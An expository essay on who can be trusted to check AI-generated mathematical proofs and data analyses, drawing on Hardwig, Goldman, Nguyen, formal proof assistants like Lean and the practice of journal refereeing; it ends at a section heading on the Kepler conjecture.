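# Who Is Trusted to Check Machine-Generated Proofs and Analyses

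## Why checking a proof or an analysis depends on trust

A mathematical proof starts from statements mathematicians already accept and arrives at a new one, the theorem, by steps that each follow from what came before. A data analysis starts from measurements or records and arrives at a conclusion about the world through calculations and choices, such as which observations to keep. Before other people build on either result, someone, called a checker, has to examine the work and report whether it holds. A checker appointed by a journal is called a referee.

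AI systems now produce proofs and analyses faster than people can examine them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once. Hadari and Koberda (2026) note in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that the results appeared much faster than mathematicians could process them, and outside much of the usual round of seminars, conferences and peer review. Some machine-written proofs are also too long for anyone to read. When Anthropic had its AI model Claude translate a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code, the result ran to 13 million lines, according to The Indian Express. Nearly everyone who wants to use such work has to trust someone else's word that it is correct.

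### What a checker does

The Indian Express gives the example of a simple theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even. Trying 4 and 10, or 6 and 8, illustrates the theorem but can't prove it, because there are infinitely many pairs. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, or 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. A reader checks this proof by asking whether each step follows, including whether the definition of "even" is right and whether m + n is always a whole number.

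Research proofs are much longer, and their authors leave out whatever a specialist can fill in. According to *Proof in the time of machines* (2023), specialists place the proof in a context they already understand, pass quickly over the familiar parts, and verify the relatively few details that differ from earlier work. This makes checking feasible, but the outcome then depends heavily on who is checking. A reader without the background cannot tell which parts are routine, and a reader with it may accept a step that only looks routine. Mistakes do reach print. Greiffenhagen, writing on how mathematicians check correctness, cites a 1935 catalogue of 500 such errors by 330 mathematicians. Mistakes also spread to work that depends on them, as when a sign error in one of the OpenAI manuscripts invalidated a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after the release.

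Checking a data analysis involves more than following steps on a page. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, took as his main example an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator, in which physicists photographed particle collisions and searched the pictures for the decay of short-lived "charmed" particles. From 270,000 interactions they picked out 47 candidate events, and kept the 37 that passed their rules for excluding false ones. One rule threw out any decay with fewer than two charged products. A checker can redo the arithmetic on the 37. It is harder to judge whether the rules threw out real events or let in false ones, and whether the equipment worked, and a reader cannot do either from the published article alone. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) contrasts experiments, which may take substantial resources to repeat,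 with mathematical proofs, which anyone can in principle work through step by step.

### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. In his example, an expert, A, has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, has none but has good reasons to think that A has looked into the matter properly. In Hardwig's view, B's belief in p is rational even if B has done no inquiry, could never become able to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. B's position is called epistemic dependence. Hardwig pointed out that if such beliefs were irrational, it would follow, oddly, that the members of a culture become less rational as it learns more, because each of them can verify a smaller share of its knowledge.

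B's reasons, however, are about A, and Hardwig held that they are not evidence for p at all. He argued that the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. He also argued that a chain of people who each rely on the next must end with someone who has the evidence, since appeals to authority alone cannot establish a truth, however many there are.

Hardwig considers the objection that a reliable person's word makes p more probable and therefore counts as evidence for it. He replies that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's. That claim is enough here too, and some invented figures show what it implies. Suppose that half of a batch of 100 proofs are flawed, and that a checker accepts all 50 sound proofs but also 30% of the flawed ones, which is the checker's miss rate. The checker accepts 65 proofs, of which 50 are sound, so a proof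 that passes has a 77% chance of being right. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance would be 95%. Both checkers would call the proofs they accept "correct", and someone who doesn't know their miss rates can't tell how far to rely on that verdict.

B could perhaps avoid depending on A for one topic by studying it. But Hardwig thought that a person who tried this on every topic would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because there is too much to learn. B can instead ask another expert, C, whether A is any good. This is often sensible, but B then depends on C's judgement of A as well as on A. The philosopher Alvin Goldman later proposed tests that a layperson might use to compare rival experts. Hardwig conceded that when even the best experts disagree, the layperson must suspend belief or settle the matter on some basis that is not rational.

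Experts are in B's position more often than the word "expert" suggests. The article on charmed particles had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different regions then divided the analysis. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analyzing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was obtained. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such a case. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the team knows it and no single member does.

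He put the point more sharply in a second paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991). According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), he held that modern knowledge rests on trust in other people, not on evidence as philosophers had supposed, and he called this trust "blind". The word is uncomfortable but apt because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* observes, a person who could guarantee the outcome would not need to trust. Later philosophers have tried to make the position less bleak. For instance, Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) proposes a way that belief based on such trust can still amount to knowledge.

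Even in mathematics, where the whole argument is on the page, few people read it. *Passages of Proof* reports one mathematician's view that no more than 5% of the profession had worked through Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Accepted proofs* (2023) quotes the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, who wrote that most papers are almost incomprehensible to mathematicians themselves, whose opinion of them "can then only repeat that of others". So the whole field may accept a theorem because a handful of people have read its proof. Anyone who relies on a checker has reason to ask who actually did the checking and whether they were able to do it.

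### Competence, honesty and independence

Competence is the ability to tell a correct claim of a given kind from a flawed one. Honesty means reporting what one found and disclosing any part one skipped or could not follow. Independence means having no stake in the answer and reaching it without relying on the author or another checker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* similarly describes listeners as depending on both the reliability and the sincerity of other people.

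Suppose a journal sends a proof about the equations of fluid flow to a distinguished specialist in knots. She has never met the author and gains nothing either way. After a month she reports, truthfully, that she found no mistake. But the proof depends on an estimate that a specialist in fluid equations would have distrusted immediately, and she lacked the background to see the problem. She is honest and independent, but her miss rate for this kind of argument is close to 100%. In the batch of 100 proofs above, her approval would leave the chance that a proof is right at 50%, where it started.

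A competent, honest colleague of the author may still share the author's blind spots or want the result to be true. In 1984, Louis de Branges of Purdue University proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a long-open statement about power series. The university's announcement, *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem*, mentioned a numerical check that he had made with a Purdue colleague. It also reported that Soviet mathematicians at the Steklov Institute in Leningrad had confirmed the proof. Their confirmation gives more reason to trust the proof than the Purdue check does, because the mathematicians in Leningrad had no share in Purdue's success.

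Independence between checkers also matters. If two checkers each miss 30% of flawed proofs, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of flawed proofs get past both, and a proof that both accept has a 92% chance of being right. If the second checker just repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 77%, no matter how many others repeat it. Real checkers usually fall in between, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

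In small fields, reviewers who are both competent and independent are hard to find. *Accepted proofs* points out that an esoteric subject has relatively few experts, with little hope of true neutrality when they assess one another's work. An editor who wants a reviewer able to follow the argument may have to choose among the author's friends and rivals.

An outsider can also judge some of these qualities more easily than others. Hardwig listed the grounds on which a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert: the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. These all concern honesty or independence, and a layperson can sometimes discover them without knowing the subject. But to confirm a suspicion that a doctor is incompetent, a patient would generally have to know what doctors know. Hardwig thought bias and bad faith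 matter less among peers, because peers can test the argument themselves and will find the culprit out. Peers cannot do this when a proof is too long for them to read.

### Four questions put to a checker

"Is it right?" usually bundles several questions together, and they call for different skills.

Checking a proof involves asking whether the argument is valid, that is, whether each step follows. For a data analysis, this means asking whether the calculations and exclusions lead from the data to the reported result. Checking also involves asking whether the argument proves the claim its author announced. A valid proof may establish something weaker than its title states, just as a sound analysis of a drug trial in men over sixty does not show that the drug works in adults generally.

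A checker may also have to judge whether the author has credited earlier work, which takes knowledge of the literature and can be awkward even for experts. Mathematicians use some "folk theorems", results that everyone accepts although nobody can point to a clear source. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* notes that referees may reject a written proof of a folk theorem as unoriginal even though they cannot cite an earlier one.

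For most of the history of mathematics, only someone who followed a proof's reasoning could check it, as the Hindustan Times explained in November 2026, so there was little need to ask whether anyone understood it. Hadari and Koberda describe understanding as a grasp of how ideas hang together that is clear enough to let one ask meaningful questions about them. By that standard, a community can have excellent grounds for accepting a theorem and still not understand it. This is how they describe the situation after software checked a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026.

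An invented case shows that someone can have one of the skills needed to check a proof and lack another. An AI system produces a proof of the "Ostrow conjecture", a claim about all curved surfaces. A senior expert on inequalities spends three weeks on it and finds every line valid. A doctoral student who has worked on the conjecture for two years cannot follow the inequalities, but she notices on the first page that the proof assumes a surface without holes. She remembers that a 1994 paper already settled that case. The expert was right that the argument is valid but would have been a poor judge of the announcement. The student was the better judge of what the proof achieved and whom it should have cited, though neither of them has yet explained why the method works.

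Such mismatches may become more common. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) envisages a growing division of labour in which mathematicians specialise in proposing, establishing or interpreting results. A mathematician's reputation in one of these activities would then be weaker evidence of ability in the others.

### The vocabulary of formal proof

Software can now take over part of the checking, and a few terms are needed to say which part.

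An *informal proof* is written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers, like the argument about 2m and 2n. A *formal proof* lays out every inference so that a machine can verify it without intuition. *Epistemic Value of Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) describes a common philosophical view that a good informal proof is a sketch of a formal one that somebody could in principle write out. Supporters disagree about whether writing it out is routine or itself creative.

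A *proof assistant* is a program in which a person or an AI system writes a proof as code, so that a computer can check every step. Most of the AI proofs in the news use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users share a library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, which human experts review. Translating a statement or a proof from prose into code is *formalisation*, or *autoformalisation* when an AI system does it. In Lean, the theorem about even numbers takes two lines:

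```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) :=
  ha.add hb
```

The first line is the *formal statement*: for any whole numbers a and b, including zero, if both are even, then a + b is even. The second line is the proof, which here applies a result already in Mathlib. Mathematicians tend to call the two lines together "a theorem", but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, stresses that Lean strictly separates them.

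The *kernel* is the program inside a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each logical step. Developers keep it small so that people can audit it. Programmers have also written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the kernel is wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that nobody then needs to trust the reasoning of the AI model that wrote the proof.

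The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid for the statement as written in the code. Suppose someone had typed `Even (a + a)` in the first line by mistake. The new statement is true, since any number added to itself is even, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of it. But it is no longer the theorem about two even numbers, and the kernel cannot detect the difference. A person has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the claim in prose. This *statement check* is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who can read the code and knows the mathematics.

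Data analyses have no equivalent of the kernel. The Hindustan Times points out that in medicine and materials science, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain. A program can repeat an analyst's calculations, but a person has to judge whether the measurements were sound and the exclusions fair, and others have to decide whether to believe that person.

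## How a non-expert can tell whether a checker is competent

People who cannot follow a proof may still be able to learn something about those who say they have followed it. A juror who did not see a crime can ask whether an eyewitness was at the scene, and how good the witness's sight is, without having any opinion about who did it. Goldman (2001) made this comparison in *Experts* and asked whether anything similar works when the expertise is intellectual. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates had already wondered whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman considered a case in which two experts contradict each other and the listener, whom he called a novice, cannot become an expert before having to decide.

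He distinguished being an expert from being thought one. An expert, in his sense, knows many truths about a subject and has the skill to apply them to new questions. Someone with a reputation for expertise may lack the knowledge or the skill. The skill matters most in a checker, because every unread proof is a new question, and knowing many theorems by heart is not enough to find a gap in it.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

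Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people in their field, their interests and biases, and their track records. Suppose a newspaper editor with a history degree must decide whether to report that an AI system has solved a famous geometry problem. Adler, a geometer, tells her the proof is correct, but Brandt, another geometer, says there is a gap on page 40.

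If Adler and Brandt argue in front of the editor, most of what they say will be *esoteric* in Goldman's sense, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether it is true. She also can't judge how well their premises support their conclusions, but she can watch how they respond to each other. If Brandt has an answer to everything Adler says, and Adler never answers the point about page 40, Brandt probably knows more about the matter and is therefore more likely to be right. The editor can have grounds for thinking Brandt's reasons are better than Adler's without sharing them. Goldman called this indirect justification and thought that Hardwig had neglected it.

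To judge a checker by how she argues with other experts, a non-expert needs to see a real exchange in reasonably full form, and most of these take place in seminars and journals that non-experts never encounter. Quick, smooth replies can also mislead. Goldman regarded them as a weak sign of mastery, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses produce them too. Mathematics has an advantage because an objector can usually name the line where a proof fails. Even so, specialists can disagree for years about whether a named step is a gap, as they have over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

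Suppose the editor learns that Adler is a paid consultant to the company whose AI system wrote the proof. Goldman thought that if the editor has no such evidence about Brandt and nothing else to go on, she is justified in trusting Brandt more. Adler may be sincere, but interests can distort sincere opinions too. Goldman cited a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests doesn't help the editor choose between experts with a similar stake, and a novice will rarely detect a bias that a whole field shares. It is also only weak evidence about competence. The specialist in knots, for example, approved a flawed proof in which she had no stake.

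Appraisals by other experts include degrees, professional accreditation and academic posts. Goldman pointed out that certifying authorities award these to candidates who, in their judgment, have mastered the methods and accept the propositions they consider fundamental. A credential therefore shows agreement with the certifiers, and its value depends on their competence. Goldman mentioned the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who doubted the expertise behind the many credentials in the mental health professions. Adler and Brandt both have doctorates and chairs in geometry, but the editor also can't tell from these credentials how often either of them overlooks a false step.

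Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise, although it seems that a novice who can't answer questions in a field shouldn't be able to mark an expert's past answers either. His solution was that a statement only experts can assess at one time may later be open to everybody. In 2001, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with a car can see that it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Because a fault has many possible remedies, a mechanic who keeps finding the right one is unlikely to be guessing.

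A track record is useful only if the correct answers eventually become known and the novice can find them. Goldman conceded that a juror can't collect the past results of the experts who testify. The editor is worse off, because a non-expert can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day but seldom gets a similar chance to see whether a proof is correct.

### When a second endorsement adds nothing

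If the editor can't decide between Adler and Brandt, the editor might ask more geometers and count how many accept the proof. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by the ratio of the checker's chance of accepting a correct proof to their chance of accepting a flawed one.

Suppose a proof is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone checks it, and an ordinary checker accepts correct proofs with probability 0.95 and flawed ones with probability 0.4. One acceptance multiplies the odds that the proof is right by 0.95/0.4, or 2.375, which raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.70. Each further acceptance by such a checker multiplies the odds by 2.375 again, if the checkers reach their verdicts independently.

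| Who has accepted the proof | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0.50 |
| One ordinary checker | 0.70 |
| Two ordinary checkers, independently | 0.85 |
| Three ordinary checkers, independently | 0.93 |
| One ordinary checker, and a second who merely follows the first | 0.70 |
| One careful checker, with a miss rate of 0.1 | 0.90 |

One careful checker provides more evidence than two ordinary ones and slightly less than three. On these figures, a rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance, because an ordinary checker rejects only 5% of correct proofs but 60% of flawed ones. A rejection therefore divides the odds that the proof is correct by 12. If three ordinary checkers independently accept a proof and a fourth rejects it, the chance that it is correct is only about 0.53.

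The follower's row illustrates Goldman's main point about agreement. Disciples who believe whatever their guru believes are exactly as reliable as the guru, but they add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman showed that the same can be true of less devoted followers. If X has already accepted a claim, Y's acceptance adds support only when

```
P(Y accepts | X accepts, claim true) > P(Y accepts | X accepts, claim false)
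```

Goldman called Y a *non-discriminating reflector* of X if Y is as likely to follow X when X's claim is false as when it is true. Y's agreement then adds no evidence to X's, even if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time. Goldman described two ways Y could be more likely to agree with X's true claims than with the false ones. Y might reach the belief by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or might examine X's reasons and be ready to reject them.

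Sharing a source does not by itself make Y a mere reflector. Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* discusses two specialists who separately read the same new book and come to believe what it claims. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from only one, because each specialist applied their own expertise to the reading. The same applies to two referees who read the same manuscript.

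The philosopher David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argued that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption, and that "going by the numbers" deserves a qualified defence. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, explains the central idea that followers may be good at recognising whom to follow. Most climate scientists may rely on a few colleagues for some of their beliefs about the climate. But they know their field well enough to tell which colleagues are reliable, so the fact that they accept these people's claims and reject others' is evidence in itself.

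To test this with the example above, suppose that half of all checkers are careful, with a miss rate of 0.1, and half are careless, with a miss rate of 0.7. The average is still 0.4, so acceptance by one unknown checker still gives a 0.70 chance that the proof is correct. A second mathematician, who has not opened the proof, then endorses the verdict, which she does only when she correctly knows that the checker is careful. Her endorsement raises the chance to 0.90, so Coady is right that someone who only follows can add evidence. But she also satisfies Goldman's inequality. Once the first checker has accepted, she endorses the verdict half of the time if the proof is correct and one time in eight if it is flawed, because most accepted flawed proofs come from careless checkers. She satisfies the inequality by judging the checker, whereas Goldman expected her to need to judge the argument.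 If the editor already knew that the first checker was careful, her endorsement would add nothing.

Barnett proposes in *Belief Dependence* that a second opinion adds nothing if anyone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. He imagines a student cheating in a logic exam who sees one answer from Anna and a different one shared by Beth and Chad. If Chad blindly copied Beth, their shared answer counts as only one opinion against Anna's. If Chad double-checked Beth's answer first, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his agreement counts for something. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey had used the possibility of such checking to argue against the principle that dependent opinions add nothing.

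In Barnett's other example, people judge the sex of chickens without ever copying each other. Dawn goes by head movements, millions of others go by strut, and each method is right 90% of the time. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and everyone else says it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. Likewise, if twenty geometers accept page 40 because they all learned the same mistaken lemma, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one geometer's acceptance, even if they have never met. The editor would learn more by asking each of them what they read and how they checked it than by asking a twenty-first geometer.

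### Who certifies the certifiers

Agreement and appraisal both assume that the people who agree or appraise are competent. The editor can ask a third expert about them, and a fourth about the third, without reaching anyone she can assess herself.

One reply is that a non-expert doesn't need a certificate at every stage. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that this can't help when two experts contradict each other, because the listener starts with equal permission to believe each and can't believe both.

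Goldman himself proposed ending the regress with track records. If novices can verify a few experts directly, they can reasonably infer that the people those experts trained or rate highly are competent too, though the evidence gets weaker at each step away from the verified expert. Goldman noted that some experts are better teachers than others, and some are stricter about whom they pass.

A chain can also run through a neighbouring field, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher called "indirect calibration". Nguyen gives an example in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. He can't judge particle physics, but he knows that nuclear reactors work and that the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. This gives him a reason to trust particle physicists as a group, and so to give some weight to how they rank each other.

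The listener may also know something about the subject already. Nguyen describes a listener whose adviser keeps producing arguments that he had not thought of but, on reflection, finds better than his own. Using only his own judgement, the listener concludes that the adviser is more expert than he is. He can also test someone on matters they both understand and, if the answers are good, infer that the person is probably reliable on the rest. An algebraist, but not a historian, could judge a geometer this way from the algebra in a geometric proof. The danger is that a person whose judgement is slightly off may choose advisers with the same fault, whose advice makes it worse, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*.

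### Fluency and the ability to check

A listener who relies on conversation may also mistake the ability to discuss a field fluently with its practitioners for the ability to do its work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the first ability *interactional expertise* and the second *contributory expertise*. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among practitioners. The usual example is Collins, who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves and could discuss their research but not carry it out.

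Goldman distinguished a field's primary questions, which researchers want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent people make of it. He allowed that someone who knows only the answers to the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense, even if largely wrong about the primary ones.

A historian of geometry might explain to the editor, better than Brandt could, what the famous problem is, why earlier attempts failed and which geometers think what about page 40. He would still be a poor choice to check page 40, because a checker has to work through the estimates himself and notice what is missing. The editor could easily confuse the two abilities because she has only what people tell her to judge either by. But the historian could help her choose a checker. He knows who has worked on similar problems, and he would probably notice if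 Adler answered a different question from the one she had asked. Goldman ended his paper by asking what kinds of intermediary could make novices' trust less blind, and people with interactional expertise, such as the historian, are plausible candidates.

### Is pure mathematics a cognitive island?

Nguyen calls a subject a *cognitive island* if only experts in it can recognise other experts. The subject must be "subtle", meaning that it has no test of expertise whose results a non-expert can read, and it must not be linked to another subject that has such a test. Axe-throwing fails the first condition because anyone can see whether the axe hit the target. Particle physics may meet the first condition but fails the second, because it is linked to reactor engineering and a non-expert can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen considers morality and the arts the most likely cognitive islands.

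Nguyen names number theory, the study of whole numbers, as a plausible example of a subtle subject, and says he can't distinguish a good proof in it from "mechanically generated garbage". It is less clear whether number theory is also isolated. Some widely used encryption depends on a theorem of elementary number theory, which guarantees that the intended recipient can recover the original message. Outsiders can see that the encryption works, which gives them some reason to trust number theorists and the degrees they award. But the theorem is centuries old, and most of the results that mathematicians are proving now aren't used in any working device. Nguyen calls subjects that are hard, but not impossible, for outsiders to test "cognitive swamps". That term suits the newer and more specialised parts of pure mathematics better than "island" does.

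Mathematics also differs from morality in that mathematicians mostly agree about who is competent in a given specialism, so they can tell an outsider whom to ask. Nguyen argues that nobody could establish a generally accepted licence for moral experts, because people with different moral views would choose different experts. The mathematicians' agreement is useful to the editor, but it comes from the group she is trying to assess.

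### Tests that an outsider can read

Some mathematical errors do become visible to everyone. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin published a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm the counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture that was published in 1966. If a checker had approved a proof of the conjecture in 1965, an editor could then have seen for herself that the checker was wrong. Few mistakes are so easy to expose, because many false claims have no counterexample that a layperson could verify, and a true theorem has no counterexample even if its proof is flawed.

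Corrections and retractions give a broader record, but a lack of them is hard to interpret. If nobody has found an error in the proofs Adler approved, he may be a careful checker, or nobody may have read them since.

Planted errors let a non-expert test a checker. An organiser collects proofs, plants errors in some of them, and seals a list of the flawed ones until the checkers have reported. An editor who knows no geometry can then compare the reports with the list. If there are ten flawed proofs and a checker must catch at least nine to pass, a checker that misses 10% of flawed proofs on average would pass about 74% of the time, and one that misses 40% would pass less than 5% of the time. The collection must also include sound proofs, or a checker could pass by rejecting everything. Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors, and the reviewers missed many of them.

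The editor still has to trust the organiser to plant realistic errors and to be right that the other proofs are sound. This takes less trust than relying on Adler about a new result, because the organiser knows where the planted errors are and can choose old proofs that many people have studied.

Proof assistants offer a test closer to Goldman's eclipse. When someone formalises a proof that human checkers have already judged, outsiders can compare the checkers' judgement with the kernel's result, provided that the formal statement matches the original claim. If the attempt to formalise the proof exposes a step that nobody can repair, the checkers who accepted it were wrong.

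Any such score applies to the kind of proof the checker was tested on. The knot specialist who missed the bad estimate about fluid flow might well have caught nine out of ten planted errors in proofs about knots.

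## How mathematicians choose referees and decide whom to believe

Editors of mathematics journals choose referees using what people in the field already know about one another, such as who has proved similar theorems and who has written careful reports before. They don't test referees with planted errors. Goldman's novice would want the same knowledge of people's past work, but editors are mathematicians and can make better use of it.

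### From submission to report

When a paper arrives, an editor who works in or near its subject reads the introduction and looks at who wrote it. The editor judges whether the theorem is new and interesting enough for the journal and whether the author seems to know the field, but nobody checks the proof yet. Editors often reject a paper at this stage if an unknown author claims to have solved a famous problem in ten pages.

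At top journals, the editor may then ask experts, often senior ones, for "quick opinions" on how important the paper is, and send it for a full technical review only if they think well of it. Greiffenhagen (2024) studied this practice in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, using 95 interviews with editors and publishers and several hundred written reports. Quick opinions save work because an expert can judge a theorem's importance far faster than anyone can check its proof. But some of the most eminent people who assess a paper therefore never vouch for its correctness. When a leading geometer is said to have "reviewed" a proof, it helps to find out whether they were asked to check it or only to judge its importance.

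The editor needs a referee who can follow the argument, and often looks among the authors the paper cites. Mathematics journals usually rely on one referee, while journals in most other fields use several. The referee normally knows who the author is, as Greiffenhagen notes, and can consider the author's reputation when deciding how closely to check the paper.

Referees differ in how much they read. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson complained in 2008 that many of them read the introduction, glance at the proofs and recommend publication if everything seems all right. Line Edslev Andersen, a philosopher who interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing, accepted that referees do not generally check papers line by line, but argued that a single referee is enough to judge validity, given how mathematicians work. Her view is easier to accept if the referee concentrates on the parts most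 likely to be wrong. A good specialist will spend most of her time on any step where earlier attempts failed and on any lemma that looks too strong. She may try the lemma on an example whose answer she knows. She will usually trust the theorems the paper cites.

Editors arrange much closer reading for a famous claim. When Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, six referees divided the manuscript between them. One referee, Nicholas Katz, went through his part line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't follow a step. One of these questions exposed a gap that Wiles could not fill at the time. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, recounts that Wiles needed help from his former student Richard Taylor to complete the proof, which appeared in 1995. Katz had heard Wiles lecture privately on the same part of the argument a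 few months before he refereed it, and had noticed nothing wrong. He was just as competent then, but as a referee he stopped at every step he didn't understand.

A referee's report usually summarises the result, comments on its importance, lists mistakes and unclear passages, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It rarely specifies which pages the referee checked in detail, so an editor who reads that the proof "appears to be correct" can't tell whether the referee spent a month on it or an afternoon. Greiffenhagen found that referees also disagree about correctness, particularly about whether a gap in a proof is serious. The editors he interviewed thought that refereeing adds some certainty but doesn't guarantee a result, and that a theorem becomes established later, when other mathematicians use it without running into problems.

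It is hard to establish whether the system works well. In 2010, Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove argued that refereeing in mathematics is relatively reliable, but they also pointed out that nobody had studied it, whereas medical researchers had studied their own reviewers extensively. Löwe has since concluded that the standard measure, how often two referees of the same paper agree, can't show whether mathematicians are exceptionally good at agreeing about correctness. Two referees may believe the same proof and still give opposite recommendations because only one finds the theorem interesting. Direct tests of how often competent readers find errors are more informative, but there are few of them.

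### How much an author's name counts

Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians about how they read published proofs, and then surveyed 118 at leading American departments. Most said they commonly read such proofs for ideas and methods they could use, not to check them. They also said they took the reputation of the author and the journal into account. Far fewer people therefore check a theorem in a good journal than read it, so later readers may not catch what its referee missed.

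*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments in which undergraduates and research mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was. Some participants read the argument with an expert mathematician's name attached, and others read it without a name. One argument, by the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, supported the claim that a million sevens occur in a row somewhere in the decimal digits of π. Nobody has proved this, but it would almost certainly be true if the digits behaved like random ones.

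In some situations, both the students and the researchers found an argument more persuasive when they knew that an expert had written it. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explained the results with a model in which the author's name matters only if the reader is unsure about the argument's status. On this model, Gowers's name would not make the two-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even any more persuasive. It would matter most for a long proof that the reader can only partly follow. The experiments measured how persuasive people found short arguments, not how carefully a referee reads a paper by somebody famous.

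Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a claim on someone's authority, and sometimes are not fully convinced by a proof they have read themselves. Such doubt is reasonable, since a person who finds no error in eighty pages may still have missed one.

Using an author's reputation is also reasonable, up to a point. Suppose that 90% of an author's proofs are right, and that a referee accepts all the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the referee accepts a new proof, the chance that it is right rises from 90% to about 96%. But if the referee trusts the author and only skims the paper, and so accepts 80% of wrong proofs, acceptance raises the chance only to about 92%. A reader who knows the author's record and assumes that the referee checked normally has in effect counted the reputation twice.

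Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, described in 2014 how this had happened with his own work. He wrote a paper on the cohomology of algebraic varieties in 1992 and 1993, and several groups of mathematicians then studied it in seminars and used it. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the material in Princeton, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

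The other error Voevodsky described lasted longer. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published an argument implying that the main result of a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where their proof failed, so either side might have been mistaken. Until the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky believed that he and Kapranov were right. By his account, the two of them had strong reputations by 1998, and other researchers doubted the result enough to stop using it, but nobody pressed them about it. Outsiders did not hear of these doubts and could still find the theorem in the literature with no correction attached.

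Peter Scholze, who also has a Fields Medal, worried about the same thing in advance. In 2020 he asked users of Lean to formalise a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details of the proof, and he had lingering doubts about it himself. Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes him as saying the theorem might be his most important to date. In May 2021 a team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the part he was least sure of, with minor corrections, and they finished the rest in July 2022.

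Many mathematicians rely on a proof only after several experts say they have checked it. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020) defend this habit in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, arguing that experts with different backgrounds and preferences validate a proof in different ways, so each further report makes a substantial error less likely. Voevodsky's seminar audiences are not a counterexample, because studying a paper is different from testifying that one has checked it.

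### The Kepler conjecture: twelve referees and a computer

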